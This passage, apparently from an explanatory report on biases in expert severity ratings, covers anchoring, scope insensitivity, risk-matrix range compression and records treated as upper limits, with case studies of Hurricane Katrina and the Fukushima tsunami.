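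Other evidence for this explanation is weak. Bystranowski and colleagues found only small and inconsistent differences between relevant and irrelevant anchors. Mayer and Rebholz deliberately varied relevance in two experiments, and both were inconclusive. Researchers also disagree about which anchors are relevant. Townson counted the anchor in the study by Wistrich and colleagues as meaningful, but Bystranowski and colleagues classed numbers from inadmissible evidence as irrelevant. Both choices are reasonable, because the anchor told the judges something about the case but the law barred them from using it.

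A past disaster can also be relevant to one rating and only seem relevant to another. Chernobyl is relevant to rating a new reactor, but it may only seem relevant to rating AI, because it is famous and involved a complex technology. If relevance does strengthen anchoring among experts, disasters that only seem relevant would distort their ratings the most.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The largest shift in anyone's estimate of a catastrophe comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute studies how to make forecasts more accurate. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

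Participants estimated the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100. The median was 6% among the specialists, 1% among the superforecasters and 5% among 912 college graduates whom the institute also surveyed. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for the specialists, 0.38% for the superforecasters and 2% for the graduates.

In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample of graduates to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Beside the question were ten examples, such as these:

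- a fair coin lands on tails (1 in 2)
- lightning kills a given person at some point in their life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becomes president of the United States (1 in 10,000,000)

The median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

Anchoring is an obvious explanation. People who see a percentage sign may think of numbers between 1 and 99, and people who see "1 in 10,000,000" may think of very large numbers. But the institute changed both the answer format and the examples beside it, so the survey results aren't enough to tell how much each contributed. It tested only percentages without examples and odds with them. To separate the two effects, it would also need to test percentages with examples and odds without them.

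Each change could also have worked without any anchoring. Percentages are awkward for tiny chances. Someone who believes the odds are 1 in 15 million would have to type 0.0000067%, and many people would round that up to 1% or not think to type such a small number. The examples also give people information, so a graduate who had never thought about the chance of a newborn becoming president might learn from them how small a probability can be. Psychologists call a list of familiar risks with their probabilities a risk ladder, and *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* examines whether ladders make people's estimates of unlikely hazards more consistent and accurate.

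The answers also fit poorly with a simple drift towards the examples. The median, 1 in 15 million, is a smaller chance than the rarest example the institute is known to have shown. Estimates that drift towards an example should stop before reaching it, unless people started from an even smaller chance. Perhaps many people used the list as a ranking, decided that extinction was less likely than a newborn becoming president, and chose a slightly smaller probability.

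This doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. The 5% estimate may be better if the examples distorted people's judgement, but the odds may be better if the percentage format did. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

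The people in the follow-up survey were not experts either. The specialists and superforecasters might have moved much less, because many of them had thought about these risks before and were used to working with probabilities. They also did substantially better than the public on 38 short-term tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But even a far smaller shift than the graduates' would matter among experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists' and superforecasters' medians for extinction differed by a factor of six, and that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, barely moved the two groups towards each other. If a new answer format shifted the specialists' estimates by a factor of 100, that would exceed the whole disagreement.

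In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute acknowledged this gap by listing better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among five topics for future research. Published comparisons of the two formats among experts are hard to find.

The survey also concerns likelihood and not severity. Extinction fixes the amount of harm in advance, so only the probability could change.

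### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above tested whether past disasters distort expert ratings of new technologies. The professionals in them valued houses, sentenced offenders, estimated medical risks or guessed at relief budgets, and the anchors were single numbers, without the story, images or reputation of a disaster such as Chernobyl. A direct test would have to give experts the same description of a technology, vary only the reference disaster that comes with it, and compare the ratings.

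Experts in such an experiment would probably anchor, since agents, judges, doctors and crisis workers all did in existing studies. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, because specialists in a new technology know a lot about how it works but have no practice at estimating the harm it does.

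## Why do severity ratings not rise in step with the harm?

Even without an anchor, a severity rating can fail to reflect the size of the harm. Scope insensitivity makes the difference between two disasters seem smaller to the rater, and range compression puts harms of very different size in the same level of the scale. These problems need different remedies, because extra levels won't help an expert to whom 300 and 30,000 deaths feel much alike, and better judgement won't help if the levels are too wide.

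### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The classic study of scope insensitivity began with an oil spill. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists put a price on such harm by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, and Exxon funded a research team to check whether the answers are accurate. The team, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave questionnaires to 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta. The questionnaires described ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl land and die, and asked what people would pay for rules requiring covers on the ponds. Only the number of birds differed between the three versions. For the main comparison, the team kept 855 answers:

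| Birds saved per year | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

When the number of birds rose a hundredfold, the average amount people offered to pay to save them rose by 10%, and the median did not change. A common explanation, from Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, is that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay based on how that picture makes them feel.

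The study is weaker evidence about severity ratings than its fame suggests. Offers varied widely between shoppers, and Desvousges and colleagues calculated that their samples would have to at least double for the differences to be statistically significant. Even then, a gap of about $10 would be far from proportionate to the harm. Payments are also limited by a shopper's budget in a way that ratings are not, since someone with only $25 to spare for waterfowl can't offer more however many birds are at stake. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, pointed out in a foreword to the 2010 edition that each shopper saw only one version and so could not compare alternatives as buyers in a market can.

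The result also suited Exxon, the sponsor, because a method that gives the same answer for 2,000 birds and 200,000 is a poor basis for a damages claim. Desvousges later wrote, however, that the result surprised him. The economist Richard Carson replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that surveys of this kind are not typically insensitive to scope, and he pointed out that Exxon had sponsored the critics. Newer work hasn't settled the argument. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) analysed what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their baseline result was ambiguous.

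### The value curve for lives

A milder theory holds that people do respond to the number of deaths, but less and less as the number grows. Psychologists took the idea from research on the senses. A candle makes a great difference in a dark room and hardly any in sunlight, and the psychologist S. S. Stevens found that the strength of a sensation usually follows a power of the physical quantity. For N deaths, the same rule is

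value = N^b

where "value" is how bad the deaths seem and b measures how well that feeling keeps up with the toll. If b is 1, twice as many deaths seem twice as bad. If b lies between 0 and 1, the curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens. At b = 0.5, the value is the square root of the toll, so a hundred times more deaths feels only ten times worse.

| Deaths multiply by | Value multiplies by (b = 1) | Value multiplies by (b = 0.5) | Value multiplies by (b = 0.32) |
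|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 9.1 |

The last column comes from an experiment on deaths in wars, reported in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996). People's judgements fitted a curve with b = 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seemed about twice as bad. (The paper gives three times, which would need b = 0.5.) But when the experimenters presented the same tolls as deaths per day, b rose to 0.99, which makes the judgements almost exactly proportional to the deaths. How much the curve flattens therefore depends heavily on how the toll is presented.

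If the curve flattens, saving the same number of lives also seems less valuable in a larger disaster. Suppose one programme cuts a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 and another cuts a toll from 99,000 to 98,000. Both save 1,000 lives, but at b = 0.5 the first seems about eight times as valuable.

Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, compare the flattening curve with two that they think people can justify. One is a straight line, on which every life counts equally. The other follows that line until the losses threaten the survival of the whole group, then bends upwards, so that each further death counts for more. Measuring severity in deaths already assumes something like the straight line. By either standard, a curve with b below 1 gives the largest disasters too little weight.

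By 2024, Paul Slovic, who helped develop the theory, had extended it to argue that our feelings average across victims when they should add up, so concern can fall as the number of victims rises. He summed this up as "the more who die, the less we care". In an Israeli experiment by Kogut and Ritov, people donated more when shown one child who needed $300,000 for cancer treatment than when shown eight children who together needed the same sum. That experiment measured sympathy, though, and a specialist who estimates a death toll from hospital records relies on sympathy much less than a donor does. The theory is therefore most worrying for raters who choose a severity level by feel.

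### The refugee camps

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested the curve on students in three experiments. In the first, 54 students played officials of a small country who had to choose between programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera by bringing clean water, one to a camp of 11,000 people and the other to a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with programmes for roads or jobs, but not with the other water programme. On a scale from −6 to +6, the programme for the small camp scored 0.45 on average and the one for the large camp −0.20, although most students understood that both saved the same number of people.

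The next experiment was closer to a severity rating. Another 162 students read about several camps, one after another, and rated the benefit of sending each a water-purification plane on a scale from 0 to 8. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive at any camp. The average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and students would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time.

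In the last experiment, 165 students decided how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. About two thirds required more lives when the disease was more common. Their median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The students then saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save. More than 60% ranked the treatments by that number, and only 16% by the proportion of patients saved.

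Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The result of the plane experiment replicated in both attempts. The result of the experiment with paired programmes failed to replicate in all three attempts, and people leaned towards the *large* camp instead. The original effect was 0.14, measured as the share of the variation in answers that camp size explained after setting aside other factors. The replications found effects of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, all in the opposite direction. The original experiment had only 54 students, a fragile basis for a general law, and its result has probably been overturned.

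The surviving result should still concern a risk panel, whose members also judge one case at a time on a short numerical scale. But the students were rating the benefit of aid, not the badness of deaths. The plane would have met an extra 45% of the need in a small camp and an extra 2% in a large one, and a student might reasonably have felt that 2% was hardly worth the flight. Ziano and colleagues suggest that the way people compare the options, their politics and what they know might all affect which pattern appears. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on specialists who rate hazards for a living.

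### Near-extinction and extinction

Similar questions arise at the top of a severity scale. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. People who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Only 23% of these British participants and 19% of the Americans chose the second.

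Most people judged the difference between nobody dying and 80% of humanity dying to be greater than the difference between 80% and 100% dying. If only deaths count, they were right, because the first difference is four times as large, so their answer isn't scope insensitivity. The minority were counting the future that extinction would cut off. When Schubert and colleagues reminded people of the long-term consequences, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. It rose to 77% and 67% when people were told that the survivors would have a long and very happy future. Among people who considered reducing extinction risk the most important cause, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

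Two experts could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about how far apart to place these two catastrophes. A scale that counts only deaths determines that distance, but if the top level is just a word such as "catastrophic", each expert has to decide it alone.

A newer experiment suggests that comparing a disaster with a smaller one can make people more sensitive to scale. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Other participants first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and their median for extinction was 9.5%.

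That is a small move in the right direction. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Someone who set priorities by expected deaths, and who would put the city first only if a disaster there were certain, would put extinction first at only about a 0.01% chance. People may have good reasons for not setting priorities this way. But the comparison also didn't change their actual priorities, since both groups weighed extinction against problems such as health care and education in much the same way.

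### Range compression

Even an expert who has no trouble with large numbers and estimates the toll correctly still has to convert it into a severity level. On deaths alone, the British scale gives Bhopal, which killed thousands, the same rating as the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions, because the top level has no upper limit. The International Civil Aviation Organization's severity table puts an accident with one or two deaths at the same level as one with mass casualties, according to Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that also sells risk-management software.

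A risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, groups both into broad bands. One square of the British matrix covers risks with a 5–25% chance of killing 201–1,000 people, so the expected death toll (the chance multiplied by the deaths) can be anywhere from about 10 to 250. Cox, whose 2008 analysis remains the standard criticism of these grids, estimated that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

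Compression can also make a risk with a lower expected toll rank higher. Suppose the hospital dosing software has a 24% chance of a failure that kills 1,000 people, and a chemical plant has a 6% chance of a leak that kills 1,100. Both chances fall in the same likelihood band, but the leak is in severity level 5 and the software failure is in level 4. The leak therefore ranks higher on any grid whose ratings rise with severity, even though its expected toll is 66 deaths and the software's is 240.

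Krisper retells an example of Cox's that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably count as "frequent", the highest frequency category on the grid. The one-ounce leak is "negligible" in severity, so it rates as a medium risk, while the ten-pound leak is at least "marginal", so it rates as a high risk. Yet the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

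Cox's most striking claim is that a grid can be worse than guessing. This happens when likelihood and severity pull in opposite directions, which Eight to Late (2009), a management blog that explains his argument, calls quite common. Disasters fit the pattern, since small accidents happen far more often than large ones. A tiny grid is enough to show the problem. Measure probability and loss from 0 to 1, split each axis at 0.5, and call a risk "low" if it falls in the bottom half of both axes and "medium" if it falls in the top half of only one. Now take a set of hazards whose probability and loss always add up to 0.75:

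- A hazard with probability 0.4 and loss 0.35 has an expected loss of 0.14, and its rating is "low".
- A hazard with probability 0.6 and loss 0.15 has an expected loss of 0.09, and its rating is "medium".

Every "medium" hazard on the line has an expected loss below 0.125, and every "low" hazard on it has an expected loss of at least 0.125. A manager who fixed the medium risks first would get every choice between a medium and a low hazard wrong, while one who flipped a coin would get half of them right on average. Real hazards don't all fall on such a line, so this is the worst case rather than the typical one.

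For that reason Cox proposed a minimum standard, weak consistency, which requires that everything in a grid's top category carry a larger expected loss than everything in its bottom category. In practice, risk matrices often fail to keep even their categories in order. A review of 30 technical papers that recommended risk matrices, published in the oil-industry journal JPT, found that most had coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red squares standing for smaller risks than yellow ones.

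Krisper notes that raters also tend to avoid the most extreme levels, which compresses the scale a little more. A five-level scale may then work more like a three-level one. He suggests adding a level above the highest anyone should need, so that the real top level no longer looks extreme.

### The case for logarithmic levels

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends these grids, lists Cox's objections and agrees that grids can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. He still values them for setting priorities consistently, focusing discussion and fitting on one page. Uneven steps also keep a scale short. If each level represents a fixed multiple of the harm at the level below, as in the fivefold British steps or the scale for nuclear accidents, a handful of levels can cover harms from a single death to many millions. Such scales are logarithmic, so the rating rises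 by one level each time the harm is multiplied by that fixed amount.

The scale's compression is harmless as long as the reader knows the multiple and the level has an upper limit. A reader who knows that level 4 means 201–1,000 deaths can recover the toll to within a factor of five, which is often more precise than the original estimate justified. Levels defined only in words are riskier because the rater may compress the differences further. A hundredfold difference in deaths spans nearly three fivefold steps. To a rater who goes by feeling, with b = 0.5, the same difference seems only tenfold and spans about one and a half steps.

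When both axes use logarithmic levels with the same multiple, adding a likelihood level to a severity level approximates multiplying the chance by the deaths, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Car makers use this idea in the safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers rank a fault by its severity, by how often drivers meet the dangerous situation and by how hard it is to control, and the sum of the ranks decides how strict the development process must be. When each level is a fivefold step, a sum that is two points higher always means a larger expected toll, but a sum that is one point higher may not. The chemical leak scores 9 and the dosing software 8, although the software has the larger expected toll. A one-point difference can also change the work required. Krisper says that moving a fault from the strictest class to the next one down can halve the development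 effort.

However, adding the severity levels of separate events makes no sense. Two software failures that each kill 300 people are both level 4, and together they kill 600, which is still level 4.

Averaging levels can mislead, as it did for the two risks that would kill 50 people and 50,000, but it isn't always wrong. Suppose nine experts expect the dosing failure to kill 30 people and a tenth expects 30,000. Their levels are nine 2s and a 5, which average 2.3, or "limited". Their death tolls average about 3,000, which is "catastrophic". Which average is right depends on why the experts disagree. If all ten are guessing at one fixed number and the tenth has probably made a mistake, averaging the levels sensibly reduces the outlier's influence. But if the spread in their estimates reflects a real one-in-ten chance of 30,000 deaths, averaging the levels hides most of the expected harm. The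 same question applies to any average of levels from the Delphi study of AI risks.

Multiplying likelihood and severity levels is common but harder to defend. Wolters Kluwer points out that British aviation guidance does this, so a "remote" and "hazardous" event appears exactly twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one. If the levels are logarithmic, multiplication also underrates rare catastrophes. A risk at likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, while a risk at 3 on both axes scores 9, although the two have roughly the same expected harm if each step on either scale is an increase by the same factor.

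## Does the worst disaster on record become the worst one experts expect?

To rate a hazard's severity, experts first have to decide how bad it could get. The UK register uses the worst plausible version of each risk, and the worst past disaster is an obvious candidate. Experts who merely anchor on that disaster may still give a higher figure, but those who treat it as an upper limit never consider one.

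### Floods in Tennessee, hurricanes in Mississippi

In 1962, the geographer Robert Kates reported on interviews with home-owners and business people on the flood plain of LaFollette, Tennessee, where a major flood had hit in 1950. Most of them saw that flood as one of a series but struggled to imagine one much larger than those they had known, so they could expect another flood and still be unprepared for a bigger one. Kates thought that recent floods set an upper limit on the losses flood-plain residents worried about, and called these residents "very much prisoners of their experience" (quoted in Yudkowsky).

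Travis recounts in *Appreciation for a 1962 dissertation and its author Robert W. Kates* that one calculation of the local creek's thousand-year flood was about one and a half times another source's "maximum probable flood". Kates also criticised the engineers for hiding this sort of uncertainty behind the phrase "engineering judgment". Yudkowsky cites 1978 research which found that dams and levees made floods rarer but so much more damaging that average yearly damage rose, apparently because people felt safe and took fewer precautions.

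Hurricane Camille became the worst storm that people on the Mississippi coast expected. It struck in August 1969 with Category 5 winds, the strongest class. *From Camille to Katrina*, by the Governor's Commission on Recovery, Rebuilding & Renewal, called it "the benchmark disaster until Katrina came along". Katrina had weaker winds when it arrived in 2005, but it was far wider. It pushed the sea up 27.8 feet (8.5 metres), against 24.6 feet (7.5 metres) for Camille, according to the Sun Herald's *Camille vs. Katrina* (2019). A county supervisor told the newspaper, "The bad thing was we gauged everything by Camille."

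One woman had bought a house where Hurricane Camille's water had only covered the docks, and her insurance agent told her she didn't need flood insurance. Hurricane Katrina put seven and a half feet of water in the house. In *After the Storm*, Latino (2025) recalls that his mother, who lived in the coastal town of Waveland, refused to leave because she had survived Camille.

Katrina's surge was only 13% higher than Camille's, but the commission counted 65,000 Mississippi homes lost, compared with 3,800 in the six counties Camille hit hardest. Some of that difference comes from Katrina's size and from 36 years of building between the storms. Harm can also rise steeply once water passes the height people have built for, so a small error in the expected surge can throw off the damage estimate by a lot.

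Forecasters also compared Katrina to Camille. The day before Katrina arrived, a local office of the National Weather Service warned of a storm "rivaling the intensity of Hurricane Camille", according to *A Failure of Initiative*, a US House committee report. That may have sounded survivable to people who had lived through Camille. The National Weather Service's *Service Assessment* (2006) shows that the National Hurricane Center also mentioned Camille but emphasised that Katrina was larger.

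These stories don't show how many people stayed because of Camille. About 80% of people evacuated, and a Mississippi congressman told the House committee that many of those who stayed had limited means. Katrina struck at the end of the month, when people on fixed incomes might not have had money for petrol. *Hurricane Katrina Who Stayed and Why* therefore separates people who couldn't leave from people who chose to stay. But earlier storms had also misled people when Camille struck in 1969. According to Lindsey (2022), in *Hurricane Camille*, some residents stayed at home because they had lived through the hurricanes of 1947 and 1965.

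### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

Engineers have better tools than householders, but a past event can limit their estimates too. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received a permit for its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 1966. It designed the plant for a tsunami 3.1 metres above the local reference sea level, because the tsunami from the 1960 Chile earthquake had reached that height at Onahama, a port to the south. Builders cut the coastal bluff down to 10 metres for the first four reactors and placed the seawater pumps at 4 metres.

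TEPCO recalculated the height several times:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960, as measured at Onahama | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' standard method, using known earthquakes in each stretch of sea | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with the 1896 Sanriku earthquake moved south to Fukushima | up to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with the earthquake of the year 869 | about 9 m |
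| 2009 | Standard method with newer seabed data | 6.1 m |
| **2011** | **Actual flood level around reactors 1 to 4** | **up to about 15 m** |

Under the standard method, engineers took past earthquakes, varied their position and angle in a computer model, and kept the highest wave. But they used only the earthquakes known for each stretch of sea, and none of those off Fukushima had produced a giant tsunami. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research body said that a tsunami like the one that struck further north in 1896 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, the deep fault zone off the coast. The trial figure of 15.7 metres came from applying that assessment.

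TEPCO's managers asked the civil engineering society to study the question further and did not build a higher defence in the meantime. The company gave its regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the site and knocked out almost all the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. Japan rated the accident at the top level of the international nuclear event scale.

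The official inquiries gave different reasons why the estimate had stayed low. The Japanese parliament's commission (2012) called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It said TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all power. The government's investigation committee found that TEPCO managers had treated the 15.7-metre figure as a hypothetical exercise and had not expected such a wave.

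The International Atomic Energy Agency (2015) gave the explanation closest to the idea that the worst disaster on record becomes the worst one experts expect. In its view, the original design had relied mainly on historical records and had given too little weight to geology. Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although similar faults elsewhere had produced earthquakes of that size, including the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960. The designers had used the height of the Chilean earthquake's wave in a Japanese harbour but had not asked whether the fault off their own coast could produce an earthquake of similar size.

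Hindsight makes it easy to judge TEPCO too harshly. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, based on a real lawsuit, about whether a city should have guarded against a flood that a blocked drawbridge might cause. Of the people told only what the city had known, 24% thought it should have taken precautions. Of those also told that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, and telling people to avoid hindsight made no real difference.

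TEPCO had the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate in 2008, three years before the Fukushima disaster. It is harder to say how seriously managers should have taken it, and Japanese courts have disagreed. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, and a higher court overturned that ruling in 2025.

TEPCO could have protected Fukushima Daiichi without believing in the larger wave. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, and the company's first tsunami estimate from historical records was also about 3 metres. But it built the plant almost 15 metres above the sea. The tsunami reached about 13 metres there, and the reactors shut down safely.

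### Near misses

People can also treat a disaster that nearly happened as evidence of safety. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) defines a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In the paper's first study, people who read about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance than people who did not. The effect appeared among both the public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters, whom Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes as professional risk experts.

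In the second study, Dillon and colleagues asked people whether they would evacuate before a hurricane and varied the stated probability of damage. Near-miss information still had a strong effect. An undamaged house can be evidence that the house is sturdy, so a sensible person might lower their estimate of the risk a little, but people who are told the probability have less reason to do so.

The details of the near miss can reverse the effect. In a companion paper by the same team, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw the event as a disaster avoided became more careless, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. In a later hurricane experiment, reading about a near miss with no bad consequences led people to protect themselves less, but reading about one with a memorable bad outcome did not.

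Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical stories, and real evacuations don't always fit it. Dillon-Merrill's *How near misses* discusses a field study of two 1996 hurricanes, Bertha and Fran. People in South Carolina evacuated for Bertha, which then missed the state, and researchers looked at whether this false alarm made people less willing to leave when Fran approached. They found that it played only a minor role in people's decisions.

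### How long a record lasts

The weakness of a record as a ceiling follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose there are m years of records, and the years are independent and alike, so that none is more prone to disaster than another. Now add the next n years. The largest event in all m + n years is equally likely to fall in any of them, so the chance that it falls in the future is

n / (n + m)

If a plant will run for 40 years and the records go back 100, the chance of breaking the record during the plant's lifetime is 40/140, or about 29%. With only 15 years of reliable measurements, it is 40/55, or about 73%. Getting it down to 1% would take 3,960 years of records. The same calculation works for floods, fires or software failures, without knowing what causes them.

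It also explains why people trust records. After 100 years, a record has an even chance of lasting another 100, which is longer than most careers, so someone who treats it as the upper limit will usually retire before it is broken.

How far the next record will exceed the old one depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which an event c times as large is c^a times as rare. The number a is called the tail exponent, and a smaller a means that extreme events are more common. An event that breaks the record has a 1/c^a chance of being at least c times as large as the old record. The median new record is therefore 2^(1/a) times the old one.

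| Tail exponent a | Median size of a record-breaking event | Size that one in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times the old record | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |

If the record covers many years, the two formulas can be combined: the chance that the next n years bring an event at least c times as large as the largest on record is about n/(n + m·c^a), where m is the number of years of records. With 100 years of records, 40 years of operation and a = 1, the chance is 17% for an event at least twice as large and 4% for one at least ten times as large.

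Suppose the worst dosing-software failure in 20 years killed 40 people, the top of level 2 on the British scale. The chance of a worse one in the next five years is 5/25, or 20%. If a = 1, a record-breaking failure has an 80% chance of landing in level 3, a 16% chance of level 4 and a 4% chance of level 5. If an expert rates the hazard at level 2 because nothing worse has happened, any record-breaking failure will exceed that rating.

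The same method applies to Fukushima. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude, so the median record-breaking earthquake is 0.3 above the old record. Before 2011, the strongest earthquake measured by instruments along the Japan Trench was the 1933 earthquake, at magnitude 8.4. By this rule, an earthquake that broke that record had about a one in four chance of reaching 9.0.

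The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the power law continues beyond the record, where there are no data. Faults have a limited length and rivers a limited catchment, so the curve must bend down somewhere. Japanese scientists wrongly thought that it did so before magnitude 9. The n/(n + m) formula doesn't depend on the tail, but it assumes that the years are alike. That isn't true for floods in a warming climate, and a fault that has recently slipped may be less likely to slip again soon.

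When a technology is new, its worst accident so far is a particularly poor upper limit on the accidents to expect. If use is growing, it makes more sense to count hours of use than years, because counting years usually understates the chance of a worse accident. If use doubles every year, the next year will bring about as much use as all the earlier years together. The chance that it also brings the worst accident so far is then about one half, provided that each hour is equally risky.

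### Too much alarm after one accident

An accident can also lead people to expect a worse one. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous social consequences even if nobody dies, because people take it as a sign that worse may follow. His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and wide public opposition to nuclear power.

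A strong reaction to an accident can be reasonable. A second accident in a new system doubles the estimated accident rate, while one more accident in a familiar system that has already had 1,000 barely changes it. Slovic argued that preventing accidents with a high signal value may justify more spending than their direct harm would suggest.

Sometimes, though, people are clearly too alarmed. Vasiljevic and colleagues cite a survey in Michigan after a fire deliberately lit to clear undergrowth had escaped. Most homeowners thought such fires were likely to escape, but 99% burn without incident.

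Vasiljevic and colleagues also describe research that may explain why one disaster causes alarm and a quiet decade causes neglect. People tend to give rare events too much weight when someone tells them the probability, and too little when they learn it from experience, because most of them haven't seen the event happen. An insurer facing a one-in-50-year loss has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and may then decide that its cover is a waste of money. After a loss, it may want more cover than it needs.

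A disaster can also make people worry too narrowly about the same kind of event. Yudkowsky cites American regulators' ban on box-cutters aboard aircraft after the September 2001 attacks as an example of learning an overly specific lesson. A panel that has just read about Fukushima may likewise overrate the risk of a tsunami and underrate the risk of a fire at the same plant.

### Many past cases instead of one

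Forecasters can still learn from the past. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed a more careful way to use it, called reference-class forecasting. A forecaster collects a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were spread, and then places the new project within that spread. This guards against the optimism of planners, who tend to look only at the details of their own project.

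In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Flyvbjerg applied the method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including an allowance for overruns. Based on past rail projects, Flyvbjerg estimated that the city would need £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, at a cost of about £776 million. His estimate was closer than the promoters', and one overrun doesn't refute a forecast that allowed a 20% chance of one, but the final cost was still almost twice the £400 million he estimated.

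Forecasters can judge the risk of a disaster better by looking at a wider class of cases. Before 2011, a forecaster who looked only at the sea off Fukushima would have found no magnitude 9 earthquake. One who looked at all the places where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another would have found four since 1950, in Kamchatka, Chile, Alaska and Sumatra. That record wouldn't have shown when the next one would happen, but it would have made it hard to call such an earthquake impossible.

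Even when forecasters consider a wide class of past disasters, they can end up treating the largest one as the upper limit. In *The Law of Regression to the Tail* (2020), Flyvbjerg warned that for hazards such as pandemics and floods, planners should expect future extremes to exceed those already seen. Forecasters can make this mistake less likely by using the full distribution of outcomes in the class, including the estimated chance of one worse than any on record.

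The hardest choice is which past cases to put in the reference class. The dosing software could belong with medical devices, computer outages or prescribing errors, and each class has a different worst case and a different likelihood of extreme outcomes. Two careful forecasters could therefore follow Flyvbjerg's steps exactly and reach different severity levels. But they would at least have to write down which cases they used, so others could question the choice.

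## How do nuclear and natural-hazard scales use landmark events?

An expert who picks a poor set of past cases spoils one estimate, but the cases chosen for a severity scale affect everyone who uses it. The nuclear accident scale is a good example because the people who wrote it recorded which disaster they had in mind.

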